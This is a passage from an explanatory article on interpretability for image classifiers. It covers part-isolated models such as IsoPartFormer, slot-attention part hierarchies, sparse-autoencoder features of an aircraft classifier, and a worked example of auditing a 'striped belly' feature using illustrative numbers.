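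However, their labels need some caution, because for each picture they remove any label for something the picture doesn't contain. A feature for both red things and circles is therefore labeled only "red" in a picture without circles. The labels fit every picture partly because this step removes the parts that wouldn't fit.

### A classifier that sees one part at a time

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, prevent leakage by building a different classifier, IsoPartFormer. It separates the object from the background and then divides the object into six parts, without human labels. Each part has a learned centre in the space of patch activity, and each patch joins the part with the nearest centre. The system learns the centres by repeatedly classifying pictures, comparing their parts with those of a few examples from each class. Extra terms in the training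 objective favour compact parts that recur across pictures. The system also learns sixteen smaller sub-parts within the six, which helps it divide the object.

Next, the classifier runs a vision transformer separately on each part, with every other patch removed and positions measured from the part's centre. This gives a vector fₖ for each part k. The classifier also computes a vector fᵤᵥ for each of the 15 pairs of parts, and fᵤᵥ depends only on parts u and v. The parts are the nodes of a graph, and the pairs are its edges.

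Each species c has a learned prototype for every part, Pₖ, and for every pair, Qᵤᵥ. The species' score is

Σₖ s·wₖ[cos(fₖ, Pₖ) − 1] + (s′/15) Σᵤᵥ [cos(fᵤᵥ, Qᵤᵥ) − 1]

Here wₖ is the share of the bird that part k covers, and s and s′ are learned constants. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect match adds nothing and every mismatch lowers the score. The classifier chooses the species with the highest score. Its explanation is the list of terms, compared with those for the next three species.

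Tomczyk and colleagues also tested other classifiers that explain their answers by regions. They made each one process its own regions in isolation, first as it was and then after retraining its last layers. Accuracy on CUB was:

| Classifier | Original | Isolated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
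| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

The middle column exaggerates the leakage, because most of these classifiers had not been trained on isolated fragments. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, so its regions contained most of the information needed to classify the pictures. SOP already processed its regions separately and lost little accuracy. ProtoViT's regions covered only 16% of the picture on average, but its predictions clearly depended on much more of it.

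### What isolation gains and costs

An explanation in terms of parts should predict what happens when someone removes a part. For IsoPartFormer, the rank correlation between the contribution assigned to each part and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. The fairest comparison is with a version of IsoPartFormer that has the same parts but unrestricted attention. When the researchers painted over parts, the correlation was 0.90 for IsoPartFormer and 0.31 for the unrestricted version.

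They also replaced the patches showing one part with patches showing the same part of a bird from another species. In the isolated version, the new part favoured its own species in 65% of cases and the original bird's species in 3%. In the unrestricted version, it favoured the original bird's species in 86%. The new part had absorbed information from its surroundings, so an auditor who inspected its evidence would mostly learn about the rest of the bird.

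Even the outlines of parts can leak information. After the researchers replaced every part with a uniform colour but kept the divisions between them, 37.5% of birds could still be identified from the unrestricted version's parts, compared with 0.7%, close to chance, from the isolated version's.

Isolation cost little accuracy:

| Classifier | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer, isolated | 91.9% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
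| IsoPartFormer, unrestricted | 92.6% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary classifier, same underlying network | 92.1% | 93.3% | 95.1% |

Including the search for parts, IsoPartFormer needs about 3.5 times as much computation as the ordinary classifier.

The guarantee applies only after the system has divided the picture, and the division uses the whole image. When the division was kept fixed, replacing the background with one from another photograph never changed the answer. When the system divided the edited picture again, the answer changed for 21.5% of birds. The outline of the bird is also imperfect. About a fifth of the area inside it is background, so reeds beside the belly could contribute to the evidence attributed to the belly.

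IsoPartFormer recognises birds by their parts but apparently can't use where the parts are relative to one another, because its classifier measures positions from each part's own centre. If someone moved the wings to the tail and the system still divided the bird into the same parts, every term would stay the same. The pairs don't seem to add this information. Tomczyk and colleagues found that preventing the two parts in a pair from exchanging information hardly affected accuracy, so the pairs mainly represent how two parts look together.

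Its parts also have no names, and they match human ones only roughly. The match was better when the classifier was less accurate. With three parts, the classifier was 92.5% accurate but divided birds into large regions that matched CUB's anatomy poorly, scoring 45 out of 100. With eight, the match score rose to 69 and accuracy fell to 91.4%.

In a pilot study, 33 people used these and other explanations to pick the right species from four candidates. They succeeded 43% of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations, 40% with heatmaps from a standard method and 25% with PDiscoFormer's explanations. IsoPartFormer's advantage was statistically significant over PDiscoFormer but not over the heatmaps. A much more faithful explanation therefore may not be much more useful to people.

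### Networks with levels for parts and wholes

IsoPartFormer has parts but no level at which they form an object. Agglomerator, a GLOM-inspired network that Garau and colleagues built in 2022, represents each image patch at several levels. In pictures of planes, neighbouring patches developed similar representations within small regions at the middle levels, and within the plane and the background at the top level. But the only evidence that the small regions were parts was a few example pictures. The network also misclassified 41% of the images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny pictures in 100 categories.

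Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, tested a more recent approach called slot attention. A slot is a vector that competes with other slots to represent patches. Over a few rounds, each slot takes in information from the patches that match it best, until different slots represent different regions. Usually all the slots are on one level, but the researchers built two versions with separate levels for objects and parts:

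- The top-down version finds seven objects and then divides each into four parts.
- The bottom-up version finds 32 parts and then groups them into seven objects.

They trained both to reconstruct DINOv2's activity from the slots. They then gave the slots to a language model and trained it to write captions and answer questions about pictures. CIDEr measures how closely the captions resemble ones that people wrote:

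| Input to the language model | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| One level, 7 slots | 99.3 | 47.5% |
| One level, 35 slots | 99.2 | 48.1% |
| Top-down, objects only | 99.4 | 47.7% |
| Top-down, parts only | 100.2 | 48.6% |
| Top-down, both levels | 99.9 | 48.4% |
| Bottom-up, parts only | 97.4 | 47.5% |
| Bottom-up, both levels | 97.2 | 47.5% |
| All patches, without slots | 104.1 | 49.3% |

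The top-down part level helped a little, especially with questions, but about half of its advantage over seven ordinary slots also appeared with 35 ordinary slots. The gains on questions were larger with two other underlying networks. The bottom-up part level made captions worse. Giving the language model all the patches worked best.

Most of the useful part slots did not match parts that people would name. In photographs with labelled parts, the top-down version located only 2.2% of the parts and the bottom-up version 1.7%. A part counted as located if its overlap with a slot's region was at least half of their combined area. The grid of patches was coarse, which makes small parts hard to match. But Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also point out that training does not favour human divisions. Dividing a chair into a back, seat and legs may reconstruct the network's activity no better than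 dividing it into other surfaces.

### Explaining a model or replacing it

Suppose a conservation group already uses the bird classifier. Training IsoPartFormer on the same photographs would give the group a second classifier whose use of parts is easier to inspect, but it wouldn't show what the first one relies on. The isolated and unrestricted versions of IsoPartFormer differ by less than a percentage point in accuracy on birds, yet they respond very differently when someone swaps a part.

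Replacing the classifier makes sense if the group is free to choose and the loss of accuracy is acceptable. The group could then find out exactly how much evidence came from a region, but not which property of the region mattered. If the part covering the belly contributes most of the evidence, the classifier might be using the belly's stripes, its colour or the reeds at its edge. To find out which, the group would still have to edit the photographs.

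### Eight features of an aircraft classifier

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied an existing classifier, a convolutional network that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the network's last set of features and chose eight latents that seemed to represent recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

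None of the eight latents matched a part perfectly. The strongest examples of one landing-gear latent also included engines, and all fifty showed Boeing 737s. The label "landing gear" therefore left out both the engines and the possibility that the latent was specific to one kind of aircraft.

Sharma then blurred the patch where each latent was most active, or that patch and its neighbours, and compared the results with blurring random places. The classifier's answer changed in:

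| Region blurred | Where the latent was active | Random place |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 1.5% of cases | 0.5% |
| Patch and neighbours | 22.0% | 4.5% |

Blurring the wider region also reduced the latent's own activity about five times as much as blurring the single patch did, so the latent depended on its surroundings. This network has no attention, but its convolutional layers spread information between neighbouring positions.

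Switching off one latent at a time never changed the classifier's answer, even when Sharma did so across the whole picture. This may be because the classifier combines many clues, or because other latents carry the same information. Switching off groups of related latents would help distinguish these explanations.

The blurring results are evidence that the classifier relies on the blurred regions, but not that it relies on the parts named in the labels. The wider region covers up to 9 of the 49 positions in the picture, and the random places blurred as a control may often show sky. A better control would blur equally large regions elsewhere on the aircraft.

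### An audit of "striped belly"

Now suppose that the bird classifier is a vision transformer, and that an auditor has labelled one of its features "striped belly". The auditor chooses photographs of a marsh bird that has stripes only on its belly and is standing among reeds. Before editing them, the auditor works out what each of four possible labels predicts about the feature:

| Edit | Striped belly | Stripes anywhere | Reeds | This species |
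|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint out the stripes | Off | Off | On | On |
| Put the bird on a lawn | On | On | Off | On |
| Put its belly on a plain bird on a lawn | On | On | Off | Off |
| Move the striped patch to its back | Off | On | On | On |

Each label predicts a different pattern across the four edits, so together the edits can distinguish the labels. The last label is included because attention could bring information about the species from the head to the belly. The auditor also repaints the belly with its original stripes, to check that editing alone doesn't affect the feature. Klotz and colleagues' edited photographs could supply some of the other changes, but not the striped patch on the back.

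The first pattern, repeated across many birds, would confirm the label. If the pattern held for bars but not for streaks, the auditor would narrow the label to "barred belly". If the feature stayed on after the striped patch moved to the back, "belly" would be wrong, although "stripes" could still be right. If the feature stayed on after the stripes had gone, or switched off on the lawn, either result would refute the label.

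The auditor also has to compare the classifier's outputs. These made-up results show the feature's average activity and the correct species' lead over the next one:

| Photograph | Feature's activity | Species' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5.0 |
| Same stripes repainted | 10 | 4.9 |
| Stripes painted out | 2 | 1.0 |
| Bird on a lawn | 9 | 2.0 |
| Striped patch moved to the back | 8 | 4.5 |

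The borrowed belly gives an activity of 8 on the plain bird. The feature therefore responds to stripes largely regardless of where they are, and the auditor should drop "belly" from the label. The classifier also relies on stripes, since painting them out reduces the lead by 4.0, but it makes little difference whether they are on the belly or the back.

To find out how much of this effect passes through the feature, the auditor paints out the stripes again while holding the feature at its original activity. Suppose the lead now falls by only 3.0. Then, if the effects simply add up, the feature accounts for

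(4.0 − 3.0)/4.0 = 25%

of the effect, and the rest takes other routes through the network. Switching off this feature wouldn't stop the classifier from using stripes.

The lawn result matters most to the group using the classifier. The feature stays active on the lawn, so it isn't a reed detector, but the species' lead falls from 5.0 to 2.0. The classifier must be using the reeds through something other than this feature, and an auditor who had tested only the label would have missed that.
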